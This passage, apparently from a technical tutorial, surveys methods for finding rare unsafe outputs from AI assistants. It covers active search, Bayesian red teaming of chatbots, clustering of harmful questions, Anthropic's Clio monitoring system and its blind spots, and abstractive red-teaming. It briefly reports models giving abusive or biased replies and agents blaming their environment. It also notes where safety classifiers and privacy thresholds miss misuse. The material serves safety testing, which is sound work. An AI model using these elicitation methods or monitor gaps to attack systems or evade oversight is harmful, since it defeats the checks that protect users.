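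The greedy rule picks only isolated answers, so she can expect 20 × 0.5 = 10 failures. It never tries the cluster, because at the start each neighbour has only a 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% chance of being unsafe. If she reads the 40% answer first and then chooses according to the result, she can expect

0.4 × (1 + 19 × 0.9) + 0.6 × (19 × 0.5) = 7.24 + 5.70 = 12.94 failures

If the first answer is safe, she has wasted one reading and can expect to find half a failure fewer than she would with the greedy rule. If it is unsafe, she can expect to find about eight more.

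This advantage depends on how strongly the neighbours resemble one another. If an unsafe first answer raised their chance of failure to only 50%, she would expect 9.9 failures, slightly fewer than with the greedy rule. The two strategies have the same expected number of failures when that chance is about 51%. The neighbour rate she measured earlier can help her estimate the chance, but an estimate based on a handful of failures could easily be on the wrong side of 51%.

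### How far ahead to look

In principle, a program could find the best choice by considering every answer she might read next, both labels it might get, every answer she might read after that, and so on until the budget runs out. But looking k steps ahead in a pool of n answers takes on the order of (2n)ᵏ calculations. For the medicine pool, that is 160 billion for two steps and 64 million billion for three.

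Looking only a few steps ahead can miss large clusters. Suppose the opening answer in the example had a 10% chance of being unsafe instead of 40%. Over two readings, trying the cluster first would find 0.64 failures on average, while reading two isolated answers would find 1, so a program that planned only two readings ahead would never try the cluster. Over all 20 readings, however, trying the cluster first would find 10.36 failures on average, compared with 10 from isolated answers alone. Garnett and colleagues prove that, for any factor, there are problems on which looking further ahead finds more positives than a shorter look-ahead by at least that factor.

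Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, prove that no polynomial-time method (roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows) can guarantee, for every pool, any fixed fraction of the finds that the best possible search would make. The proof uses artificial pools in which a small secret set of items encodes the location of a large group of positives. A polynomial-time method has almost no chance of finding the secret set, or of finding the group without it.

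A real pool is unlikely to be arranged like this, so fast methods may still do well in practice. But the result implies that evidence for a selection rule has to come from tests on pools similar to the one the tester wants to search.

Jiang and colleagues propose a faster approximation called efficient nonmyopic search, or ENS. For each answer the tester might read next, the program pretends that she will choose all her remaining answers at once, immediately after seeing its label. It then calculates

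score = chance that this answer is unsafe + expected total of the highest chances among the other answers

where the total covers as many answers as she would have left to read. With the 10% opening answer and 20 readings left, the total is 19 × 0.9 = 17.1 if the answer is unsafe and 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 if it is safe. The score is

0.1 + 0.1 × 17.1 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 10.36

An isolated answer scores 0.5 + 9.5 = 10, so ENS tries the cluster. With 11 readings left, the two options tie at 5.5, and with fewer than 11, ENS picks an isolated answer. The rule explores when there is time to benefit and becomes greedy towards the end, and it doesn't need a setting for how much to explore.

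ENS still requires a lot of computation, because the program has to work out how each possible label would change the other estimates. Jiang and colleagues reduce the computation by using a nearest-neighbour classifier, in which a new label affects only nearby items. On drug-discovery data, they could rule out more than 98% of the candidates at each step without calculating their full scores.

For larger pools, Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett trained a small neural network to imitate ENS on synthetic problems (*Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, 2024). For each item, the network receives the estimated chance that it is a positive, the remaining budget, and two measures of how promising and how close its neighbours are. They report that the network performs only slightly worse than ENS, and they used it on pools of up to 6.7 million items, well above the 200,000 answers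 considered here. But much of the evidence comes from searches for molecules or materials, and text embeddings may not group unsafe answers as reliably.

Whichever rule she uses, reading in large batches makes the search less effective, because the program chooses the whole batch before it receives any of the labels. Jiang and colleagues construct problems in which the best one-at-a-time search beats the best batch search by a factor that grows in proportion to the batch size. These are extreme cases, but they support starting with single documents, as AutoTAR does.

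If the tester needs a batch, the program can choose answers one by one, updating its estimates after each choice as if that answer were safe. This steers later choices away from answers similar to those already in the batch. Under the greedy rule, the batch has close to the best possible chance of containing at least one failure. That would suit the start of a search, when she needs a first example from a new group. Later, when she wants as many failures as possible from a group she has already found, it would spread her reading too widely.

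### Giving less credit for more of the same

Active search in its basic form treats all failures as equally valuable. After finding 40 wrong doses for children, the tester would probably learn more from a second dangerous answer about drug interactions than from a 41st wrong dose. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, change the goal to reflect this. If the search has found m positives of one kind, that kind contributes log(m + 1) to the total value, using the natural logarithm. The immediate value of reading another answer is then

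chance that it is a failure of this kind × [log(m + 2) − log(m + 1)]

added up over all kinds of failure it might be.

Suppose she has found 40 failures in group A and one in group B. One unread answer has a 90% chance of belonging to group A and another has a 10% chance of belonging to group B. Their values are

group A: 0.9 × (log 42 − log 41) = 0.022

group B: 0.1 × (log 3 − log 2) = 0.041

She should read the possible group B answer first, although it is much less likely to be unsafe.

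Nguyen and Garnett also consider the square root, which reverses the order by giving group A a value of 0.9 × (√41 − √40) = 0.071 and group B a value of 0.1 × (√2 − 1) = 0.041. Which function is better depends on what the company plans to do with the failures. If one correction to the assistant's dosing information would fix all of group A, further examples have little value and the logarithm makes sense. If someone has to correct each answer by hand, every failure counts and the original goal is better.

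Nguyen and Garnett combine this idea with a look-ahead like that of ENS. In a toy problem with one target region in the centre of a square and others in the corners, ENS found many targets but took too many from the centre, the easiest region to identify. Nguyen and Garnett also extend the earlier hardness proof to goals that reward variety, so such goals don't make the search problem any easier.

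Their method also needs an estimate of how likely each item is to belong to each kind of failure. The tester can list known kinds, such as wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, but not kinds that nobody has noticed. She could add a class called "other", but finding one of the medicine pool's 20 isolated failures would then reduce the value of finding the next, even though each is unsafe in its own way. It would be better to give every isolated failure the full value of a first find, if the classifier could recognise them at all.

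### Bayesian red teaming

Lee and colleagues applied similar ideas to chatbots in the 2023 paper *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. They searched fixed pools of prompts for ones that led a model to reply offensively. Unlike the medicine tester, they did not have the replies in advance, and wanted to find as many failures as possible with a limited number of queries.

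Their method first tries some random prompts. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how offensive the reply to each remaining prompt will be. The model bases each prediction on the results for similar prompts and estimates how uncertain it is. The method chooses the next prompts by expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt's offensiveness score would exceed a reference score, counting any shortfall as zero. A prompt that is certain to exceed the reference by 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.1. One with an equal chance of exceeding it by 0.4 or falling short has an expected improvement of 0.2, so the method chooses the less certain prompt.

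Expected improvement usually uses the best score so far as its reference, which would lead the program to look for ever more offensive replies. Lee and colleagues therefore cap the scores used for the reference at the threshold for counting a reply as offensive. They also penalise prompts whose wording overlaps with earlier successful prompts, and adjust the penalty during the search to keep the results varied.

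The table shows the share of 20,000 prompts that led BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, to give a reply the judge scored as offensive. The first two pools contain prompts written by language models, and the others come from collections of dialogue. The last two columns use a classifier's score for how offensive the prompt itself is.

| Pool of prompts | Random | Feedback | Most offensive prompts | Feedback plus prompt score |
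|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

Feedback-based selection found more failures than random selection in every pool. In the Bloom pool of a million prompts, it found about 2,060 failures by trying 2% of the prompts, compared with about 160 for random selection. The random rate implies about 8,000 failures in the whole pool, so feedback-based selection found roughly a quarter of them. A second version, which also replaces individual words in the prompts, raised the success rate there from 10.3% to 39.1%, but it no longer chooses from a fixed pool.

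Picking the most offensive prompts did better than feedback alone in three of the five pools, and adding feedback to the prompt score made no difference for ConvAI2. A tester should therefore check whether a simple score already finds most of the outputs she is looking for before building a more complicated search. In the medicine pool, she might start with answers that mention both a child and a dose.

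However, part of the success of offensive prompts may be an artefact. The judge read each prompt together with its reply, so an offensive prompt could have led it to flag a harmless reply. Lee and colleagues also ran a test after removing the prompts that the classifier had labelled offensive, which should reduce this problem. Among the remaining Bloom prompts, random selection succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for choosing the highest prompt scores and 6.4% for combining the prompt score with feedback. For ConvAI2, feedback again made no difference, and selection by prompt score succeeded 3.4% of the time with or without it.

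## Reviewing outputs cluster by cluster

The tester can have a program sort the whole pool into clusters of similar answers and then choose which clusters to review, instead of choosing answers one at a time. This could lead her to group B even if all her seeds came from group A, because the program would form a cluster of drug-interaction answers whether or not she had thought to look there. The difficulty is that almost every answer in the cluster would be safe.

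### How programs form clusters

The most common method, k-means, requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. It places that many centres among the embeddings, assigns each output to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its outputs, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Every output ends up in a cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

Density-based methods, such as HDBSCAN, find regions where outputs are packed closely together. They don't need the number of clusters in advance, and they leave stray outputs unassigned. Hierarchical methods start with each output in its own cluster and keep merging the two closest clusters until the remaining ones are too far apart.

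These methods use only similarity, so the tester still has to incorporate the safety labels. In 2023, Kour and colleagues at IBM compared four ways of doing so.

### Four ways to combine similarity with harm

Kour and colleagues wanted to find clusters of questions that tend to get harmful responses from a given model. They built AttaQ, a collection of harmful questions, some taken from people's attempts to provoke a chatbot and others generated with a language model. For some of the questions, the language model took 94 offences from Wikipedia's page on crime, listed about eight actions involved in each, and wrote questions that someone planning those actions might ask.

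The team embedded only the questions. A reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmless responses. Its training also covered helpfulness, so a low score may sometimes mean a response was unhelpful rather than harmful.

In the cluster-then-filter method, HDBSCAN first groups the questions by meaning alone, and the program then keeps the clusters whose median score is low. This works badly when failures are a minority of their cluster. Suppose the 50 failures in group A share a cluster with 2,000 similar but safe answers. The median answer is safe, so the program discards the cluster, even though 2.4% of its answers are unsafe, about 49 times the base rate.

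The tester could fix this by ranking clusters by the share of answers the judge flags, which would make this cluster stand out. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers would flag about 47 of these 2,050 answers, or 2.3%, compared with 0.145% of the whole pool.

The program removes the questions that got harmless responses, then clusters the rest. In the medicine pool, the 50 failures would form a cluster that looked entirely dangerous, because the program had already removed the 2,000 safe answers around them. If the company then made the assistant refuse all such questions, it would block 40 safe answers for every dangerous one.

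**Mix meaning and harm in one distance.** Kour and colleagues call this semantic-value fusion clustering. It replaces the ordinary distance between two questions with

distance = cosine distance + λ × (first score + second score)

where cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, and λ is 0.1. Take two questions with a cosine distance of 0.10. If both responses score 0.1, the new distance is 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12. If both score 0.9, it is 0.28. Questions that got harmless responses therefore move apart, and the density-based method is less likely to cluster them.

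The added term can never exceed 0.2. The scores will therefore largely determine the clusters if most questions in a collection are much closer together than that, but will hardly matter if the questions are much further apart. The team chose λ by experiment and suspected that it might need adjusting for every dataset.

**Merge only clusters with similar scores.** The team's preferred method, homogeneity-preserving clustering, is hierarchical. It takes the two clusters with the smallest average distance and calculates how much merging them would increase the variation in scores:

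increase = (n₁ + n₂) × variance of all the scores − (n₁ × variance in cluster 1 + n₂ × variance in cluster 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions in the two clusters. The program merges them only if the increase is below 0.01. It stops when the closest remaining clusters are at least 0.2 apart, and discards any cluster with fewer than 10 questions.

The formula simplifies to n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times the squared difference between the clusters' average scores. Two single questions can therefore merge if their scores differ by less than 0.14. The limit falls to 0.045 for two clusters of ten and 0.014 for two clusters of 100, which helps explain why the method produces many small clusters.

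### What the comparison found

Kour and colleagues tested five models, each with no special instruction, with an instruction to be harmless, and with an instruction to be toxic. The table gives results for three of the models, averaged over these conditions and over the five clusters with the lowest median scores. Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a cluster. Agreement measures how well the clusters match the collection's labels for types of harm, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning a perfect match.

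| Model and measure | Cluster, then filter | Filter, then cluster | Mixed distance | Merge similar scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-instruct: harmlessness | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| MPT-instruct: spread | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MPT-instruct: agreement | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| MPT-instruct: cluster size | 43.3 | 34.5 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Falcon: harmlessness | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
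| Falcon: spread | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Falcon: agreement | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Falcon: cluster size | 43.2 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 17.6 |
| Llama-2: harmlessness | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2: spread | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2: agreement | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2: cluster size | 43.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 |

The clusters found by the team's preferred method were the most harmful for every model except Falcon. For Falcon, the mixed distance had a harmlessness score of 0.09, compared with 0.27 for the preferred method (lower means more harmful). However, the mixed distance sometimes found no clusters. Its average cluster size for Falcon was surprisingly small, at 7.2, possibly because runs without clusters were averaged in as zeros. That would also make its harmlessness score look lower than it was.

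The preferred method also had weaknesses that the team played down. They write that it agreed best with the harm labels for every model, but for Flan-UL2 it scored 0.16, while clustering before filtering scored 0.18. The preferred method also had the lowest silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to other clusters, for four of the five models. For MPT-instruct, it scored 0.14 against a best of 0.28.

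A low harmlessness score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the methods use the scores to form the clusters. These methods should find clusters with low scores even if similar questions did not tend to get similar responses. The agreement measure avoids this circularity, but it tests whether the clusters match types of harm, not whether new questions from the same region would also get harmful responses.

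The preferred method doesn't solve the problem of the missing safe answers either. If the medicine tester's judge gives only a 0 for unsafe and a 1 for safe, merging even one unsafe answer with one safe answer raises the variation by 0.5, far above the limit. The program would therefore merge failures only with other failures, and would report a cluster of 50 without showing the 2,000 safe answers around them. The tester would need something like the neighbour rate to see that most of the region is safe.

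The method is also hard to run at scale because it compares every pair of items. 200,000 answers form about 20 billion pairs, and storing the distances at four bytes each would take about 80 gigabytes. Clustering by meaning alone can use k-means, which scales better. Its clusters also don't depend on the labels, so the tester could sort the questions once and compare how this year's and last year's assistants did on the same clusters.

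To make the clusters easier to read, Kour and colleagues had a language model write a title for each one based on a varied selection of its questions. The cluster titled "How can I steal without getting caught?" also included a request for pranks that might make a rival at work quit, which someone who read only the titles would miss.

### Whole clusters or single documents

Retrieval researchers had long hoped that a search could return whole clusters. Voorhees compared this approach with the cluster search described earlier, which picked individual documents from the best clusters. The table shows the share of retrieved documents that were relevant.

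| Collection | First 10: whole clusters | First 10: individual documents | First 20: whole clusters | First 20: individual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED | 54.7% | 59.7% | 45.2% | 46.5% |
| CACM | 16.7% | 19.2% | 13.5% | 13.1% |
| CISI | 20.9% | 26.6% | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| INSPEC | 24.9% | 28.4% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

Whole clusters did worse in every case except CACM after 20 documents. Even in MED, where relevant documents lay closest together, the clusters contained too many irrelevant ones. Both kinds of cluster search could also miss many relevant documents. In CACM, an ordinary search found 38% of the relevant documents within its first 20 results, while retrieving whole clusters found 16% and retrieving individual documents from clusters found 18%.

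Voorhees suggested that her clustering method might be partly to blame. She used single-link, a hierarchical method in which a document can join a cluster if it resembles any one member. As a result, fairly similar documents sometimes ended up far apart in the hierarchy, so another method might have done better.

Liu and Croft, in *Experiments on Retrieval of Optimal Clusters*, later showed how much choosing the right clusters could improve a search. They took the first 1,000 results for each of 100 queries on a collection of 556,077 news and government documents, and formed clusters of five similar documents. If a program had always picked the clusters with the most relevant documents, 85% of its first five results would have been relevant, compared with 41% for an ordinary search. When it instead ranked the clusters by how well their combined text matched the query, the share fell to 32%.

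For the query "African civilian deaths", the top-ranked cluster had only one relevant document, but that document was long and used the query's words so often that the whole cluster scored well. Another cluster had no relevant documents but ranked fourth because different documents in it contained different words from the query. Two clusters made up entirely of relevant documents ranked 13th and 77th.

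Liu and Croft therefore had the program check how evenly the documents in a cluster matched the query:

unevenness = average of (document's score − cluster's score)²

The program returned whole clusters only when some had a high score and low unevenness, and otherwise used the ordinary ranking. It chose clusters for 36 of the 100 queries, and the share of relevant documents among the first five results rose from 41% to 45%. On two smaller news collections, the gains were one or two percentage points. The program had learned its settings on one of these collections, so its result there is weaker evidence.

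A search program can use clusters without returning them whole. Liu and Croft mention work in which a document's score depends partly on its cluster, though the program still ranks single documents. The medicine tester could similarly combine each answer's judge score with the share of answers flagged in its cluster. An answer with a middling score would then move up her reading list if the judge had flagged much of its cluster, but she wouldn't have to read the rest of the cluster.

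### How many outputs a cluster needs

Rare failures form their own cluster only if the pool is large enough. If one output in 2,000 is unsafe, as in the medicine pool, and half of all failures belong to one group, then one output in 4,000 belongs to that group. The pool would need 40,000 outputs to contain, on average, ten failures from that group.

Kour and colleagues used a minimum cluster size of ten. If a failure occurs once in 4,000 outputs, a tester who collects 40,000 outputs has only about a 54% chance of getting ten or more examples of it. She would need about 63,000 outputs to raise that chance to 95%. If the failure occurred once in 200,000 outputs, she would need 2 million to get ten examples on average.

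These figures assume a perfect judge. A judge that catches 90% of failures would flag only nine of the expected ten, which is below the minimum. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe answers, it would raise 40 false alarms among the 40,000 outputs. If most of these were alike, the largest cluster of flagged answers would consist of mistakes.

If the program clusters safe and unsafe outputs together, the ten failures might be in a cluster of hundreds of answers. That cluster easily passes the minimum size, but its title or median would probably not reveal the failures. Lowering the minimum doesn't help, so the tester needs smaller clusters or a judge score for every answer.

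She can also narrow the pool by subject before clustering. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 answers concern children and include all 50 failures in group A. Failures then make up 0.5% of the narrowed pool, ten times the original base rate. Narrowing by subject keeps the safe answers about children, unlike removing all the answers judged safe, so she can still see how common failures are in each cluster.

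### Clio and clusters of real conversations

Some developers now cluster conversations to learn how people use their models and where safety systems fail. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. Clio works as follows:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation in at most two sentences, for example "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"
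2. A program embeds these answers and clusters them with k-means, sometimes into thousands of clusters.
3. A model names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that the name also reflects what sets the cluster apart.
4. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, or a twentieth of a cent each. At that rate, the medicine pool would cost about $98 to process.

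The question in the first step determines which conversations count as similar. If the medicine tester asked only what the user wanted, conversations with correct and incorrect doses for children would get the same summary. She would do better to ask which dose the assistant recommended, and for whom. Clio's summaries leave out personal details to protect users, but hers would have to keep the child's age and the dose.

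Clio revealed some abuse that a reviewer reading conversations one at a time would have missed. In one large cluster, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic's staff investigated, found a coordinated network and removed it. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Both clusters showed misuse by users rather than unsafe outputs, but some model failures may also be visible only across many conversations.

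Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. A language model rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and where they differed, one of them was probably wrong.

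In this way, the researchers found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes, and 60% of a cluster of requests for a novel with extreme sexual and violent content. They also wrongly flagged advice on job applications, questions about computer security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The medicine tester could compare two judges in the same way and read answers from the clusters where the judges disagreed most.

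This check treats the model's ratings as correct. On 200 conversations, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings. But the classifiers had already flagged half of those conversations, so concerning cases were far more common than in an ordinary pool, as they are in many checks of judges.

In tests of the other steps, reviewers judged 96% of the 200 summaries accurate. The main errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out a request. Reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and found that on average 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there.

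In a test of the whole system, Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations into 20 known topics with 94% accuracy. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the fall partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or summarising such material.

These results show that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but each known topic made up about 5% of the ordinary set, a hundred times the medicine pool's base rate. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. They also keep the number of clusters secret because it could reveal how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

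In its ordinary mode, Clio protects privacy by discarding clusters with too few conversations or accounts, which makes small clusters even harder to see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines whether Clio's results can leak private information, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. At that minimum, Clio would discard group B's 30 failures even if it put all of them, and nothing else, in one cluster. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations and restricts access to the results. An outside evaluator who received only the ordinary summaries could not turn it off.

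### Clusters of agent transcripts

Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer as an agent. It did this after releasing an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, to look for risks that earlier testing had not anticipated. Several papers from 2026 apply similar methods to agents. *TraceDance* (2026) follows Clio's approach with 10,000 sessions from each of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A model describes the subject and type of task in short phrases, k-means sorts each set of phrases into 20 clusters, and a stronger model names the clusters and checks that they make sense.

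The clusters give an overview of what people ask agents to do, but they are too coarse to reveal rare failures. When an agent compresses its record during a long session to make room for more, the model describes only the conversation before the first compression, so anything the agent did later has no effect on the clusters. For specific failures, such as an agent blaming its environment for problems it caused, *TraceDance* relies on a list of 28 families of behaviour chosen in advance.

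Other researchers cluster descriptions of what the agent did. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a judge model describes six aspects of each transcript, including the result, the main cause of any error, and how the agent planned and checked its work. The judge receives the full transcript, the intended solution and the files the agent left behind. It writes free text instead of choosing from fixed labels, and a later step clusters the descriptions into categories.

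Seeing the intended solution should help the judge recognise errors. But the judge names only one root error per transcript, so it might leave out a harmful step if something else caused the task to fail. The medicine tester would need to ask a separate question about harm, such as "Did the agent do anything the user had forbidden?", even about transcripts in which the task succeeded.

The wording of the descriptions also affects which failures are grouped together. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) borrows a method from social science in which researchers develop categories from their material instead of choosing them beforehand. A model is instructed to name the kind of behaviour, not the events. If an agent asks for the same directory three times, the model should write "re-examines same ground without advancing" rather than "requests directory listing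 repeatedly". Similar behaviour in very different tasks can then get similar descriptions.

Clustering outputs by a model's descriptions of them could bring together some failures that would otherwise look isolated. Suppose one output in the medicine pool recommends a herbal remedy despite the user's liver disease, and another recommends an exercise despite the user's broken rib. Their subjects have little in common, but a model might describe both as "ignores a condition the user has mentioned". The description is useful only if the model identifies the mistake, and a description as broad as "gives unsuitable advice" would group serious failures with trivial ones.

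Neat clusters with sensible names can still hide failures, so someone has to read the original transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading some in full and sampling others, either at random or because they show signs of trouble, such as tool errors or success in suspiciously few steps. For a particular event, reading about five turns before and after it may be enough.

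The tester can also use failures she already knows about to check the clusters. With 12 known failures, for example, she can see which clusters they fall into, whether the judge flags an unusual share of the answers in those clusters, and whether the cluster names give any hint of the problem. If the failures are scattered among large clusters with harmless names, she should change the question used to describe the answers, or go back to searching from individual failures.

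## Generating new prompts and responses from the failures found

A search of a fixed pool can find only the failures that are already in it. To find others, the tester can have a language model write new questions for the assistant. If the assistant recommended an adult dose for a toddler with a fever, the model might write questions about toddlers with earache or older children with fevers. The judge labels the answers, and the new failures guide the next batch of questions.

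This is still relevance feedback, but the model can write endless variations of a question, so there is no fixed total of failures to measure recall against. The tester can report the share of questions that led to a failure, but that share depends on which questions the model writes. A model that wrote only questions about children's doses might find many failures but never find one involving a dangerous drug combination.

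A search may also generate questions that no user would ask. Rahn and colleagues argue that fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures, and that programs that optimise individual prompts find failures that depend on very specific wording. Their method, abstractive red-teaming, searches for categories of question that often lead to failures.

### Searching for categories of question

A category is a short description, such as "The query is in English. The query asks about dogs." Each sentence in it is an attribute. The method uses four models:

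- A category generator writes combinations of attributes that are common in real questions.
- A query generator writes realistic questions that fit a given category.
- A reward model scores how badly a question and its answer break one written principle, such as "The assistant should not be racist."
- A filter model scores how innocent the question is. If a question asks too openly for bad behaviour, the program gives it the lowest possible reward, whatever the answer.

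To train the two generators, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million public user questions and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each one with ten attributes. A category's score is the average reward for 16 questions written to fit it.

One of their two search methods, Query-Category Iteration (QCI), works as follows:

1. Generate 240 random categories, write one question for each, and score the target model's answers.
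2. Keep the five questions with the highest scores.
3. Ask a strong language model what those five questions have in common. Its list of attributes becomes the current category.
4. Write 240 more questions, some from new random categories and the rest from subsets of the current attributes.
5. Score the answers and keep the best five questions from the old and new ones together.
6. Repeat from step 3.

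In the medicine example, the model might describe the best five questions as asking about a child under six, naming a painkiller by brand and requesting a table. The program would then write 60 questions with one of these attributes, 60 with two, 60 with all three, and 60 from random categories. If questions without a brand name scored just as well, some would enter the top five, and the next description would probably leave the brand out.

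QCI applies relevance feedback to descriptions. Step 3 serves the same purpose as Rocchio's average, and the paper calls the new category the "centroid" of the high-scoring questions. QCI has no term that moves the search away from safe answers, but testing subsets of attributes helps show which ones matter.

Like Rocchio's method, QCI can also lose the differences between kinds of failure. If three of the best five questions were about children's doses and two were about drug interactions, their common description might be only "asks about medicines". Rahn and colleagues found that each search settled quickly and depended heavily on its first questions, so they ran 15 separate searches and reported the best category they found. The medicine tester should keep all 15 results, since the lower-scoring searches may have found different kinds of failure.

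The other method, Category-Level RL (CRL), uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The category generator writes pairs of categories, and training makes the higher-scoring category in each pair more likely and the other less likely. CRL changes only the category generator and leaves the query generator as it was, so the questions remain fairly natural.

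### How much better than random sampling

Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against twelve principles based on Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. For the first four, they compared both methods with scoring random categories, and allowed each method 102,400 questions per run. The table gives the score of the best category found for two of the principles, averaged over three runs.

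| Model | Illegal activity: random | QCI | CRL | Religious discrimination: random | QCI | CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −2.25 | 1.58 | 3.21 | −0.90 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Gemma | −2.26 | 0.41 | 2.15 | −1.62 | 2.66 | 2.26 |
| Qwen | −2.73 | 1.27 | 1.86 | −1.29 | 4.14 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.13 | 2.40 | −1.71 | 2.82 | 2.57 |

These are reward-model scores, not failure rates, and are comparable only within one principle. The reward model learned from pairs of examples in which another model had picked the worse one. A gap of 1 between two examples' scores means the reward model gives the higher-scoring example about a 73% chance of being the worse one, and a gap of 4 means about 98%.

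CRL and QCI both beat random sampling in every setting. On Llama, CRL found a higher-scoring category than QCI for 11 of the 12 principles, but QCI improved faster when few questions had been asked. Luck is unlikely to explain the advantage over random sampling, because the random method could score 6,400 categories and keep the best, which gave it at least as many chances of a lucky high score as the other two.

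These results are weaker evidence about surprising failures, because Rahn and colleagues switched off the filter for this comparison. When they searched for abusive replies from GPT-4.1-Mini, CRL's best category had more than ten attributes and included explicit instructions to be rude. QCI's best category also included requests for insults. A company would want to know about such weaknesses, but they differ from abusive replies to ordinary questions. The same reward model guided the search and measured its success, so the methods' gains may have come partly from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

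With the filter on, the search found some categories that look harmless. One, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, was questions in Russian asking for a set number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. The answers often listed "aggressive migrants" as a problem. Rahn and colleagues checked this category with a separate judge and a written rule, and found that about 29% of the answers presented migrants as a problem.

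They then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome. Every change they tried lowered the rate. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 often claimed to have a childhood and family when asked in Chinese for a short, informal essay about the Spring Festival. The researchers removed one attribute at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least. They first removed the requirement that the question be concise and direct, then the word count, the Chinese language and the informal style, which left only the subject. The failure rate fell as they removed attributes. A developer could use such a test to decide which features of a question to investigate.

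### A category as evidence of clustering

If 29% of new questions in a category lead to failures, a question that fits the same description as a known failure has a 29% chance of failing too. This is like a neighbour rate of 29%, if every question that fits the description counts as a neighbour. For failures as rare as those in the medicine pool, a 29% rate would be 580 times the base rate.

The tester needs new questions to measure this rate, because it will look too high on the questions that led the program to choose the category. She also needs more than a few, because if 5 of 16 new questions led to failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

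Finding such a category shows that some failures cluster together, but not how many are isolated. The program reports its best categories but not the failures that fit none of them.

A category with a high failure rate may matter little if users rarely ask questions that fit it. Suppose one question in 10,000 fits a category with a 30% failure rate, which produces 30 failures per million questions. Another category has a failure rate of only 0.1% but covers 5% of questions, so it produces 50. A search for the highest average score would favour the smaller category. Adding attributes can make this problem worse, because each one narrows the set of users who might ask such a question.

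The tester can search her pool for questions that fit a category to see how common they are. If 400 of the 200,000 questions fit, she can read those answers and count the failures. This gives her a failure rate for questions that people have actually asked, which the generated questions cannot provide.

### Planning questions from earlier results

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar loop to assistants that answer questions about meetings. They looked for answers that misreported the transcript or left out important information. These are errors of quality, not safety, but the experiment is a useful test of whether feedback helps.

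In each round, a language model called the planner reviews the results so far and chooses ten kinds of reasoning to test, such as remembering who said something or putting events in order. The planner never receives the transcript, but a second model does and writes a question for each kind of reasoning. The program discards questions that are too similar to earlier ones and replaces those that have no answer in the transcript or that nobody would naturally ask. The assistant then answers, and a judge scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. An answer fails if either score is 3 or less. The judge receives only the transcript, question and answer, so the planner's expectations cannot influence it.

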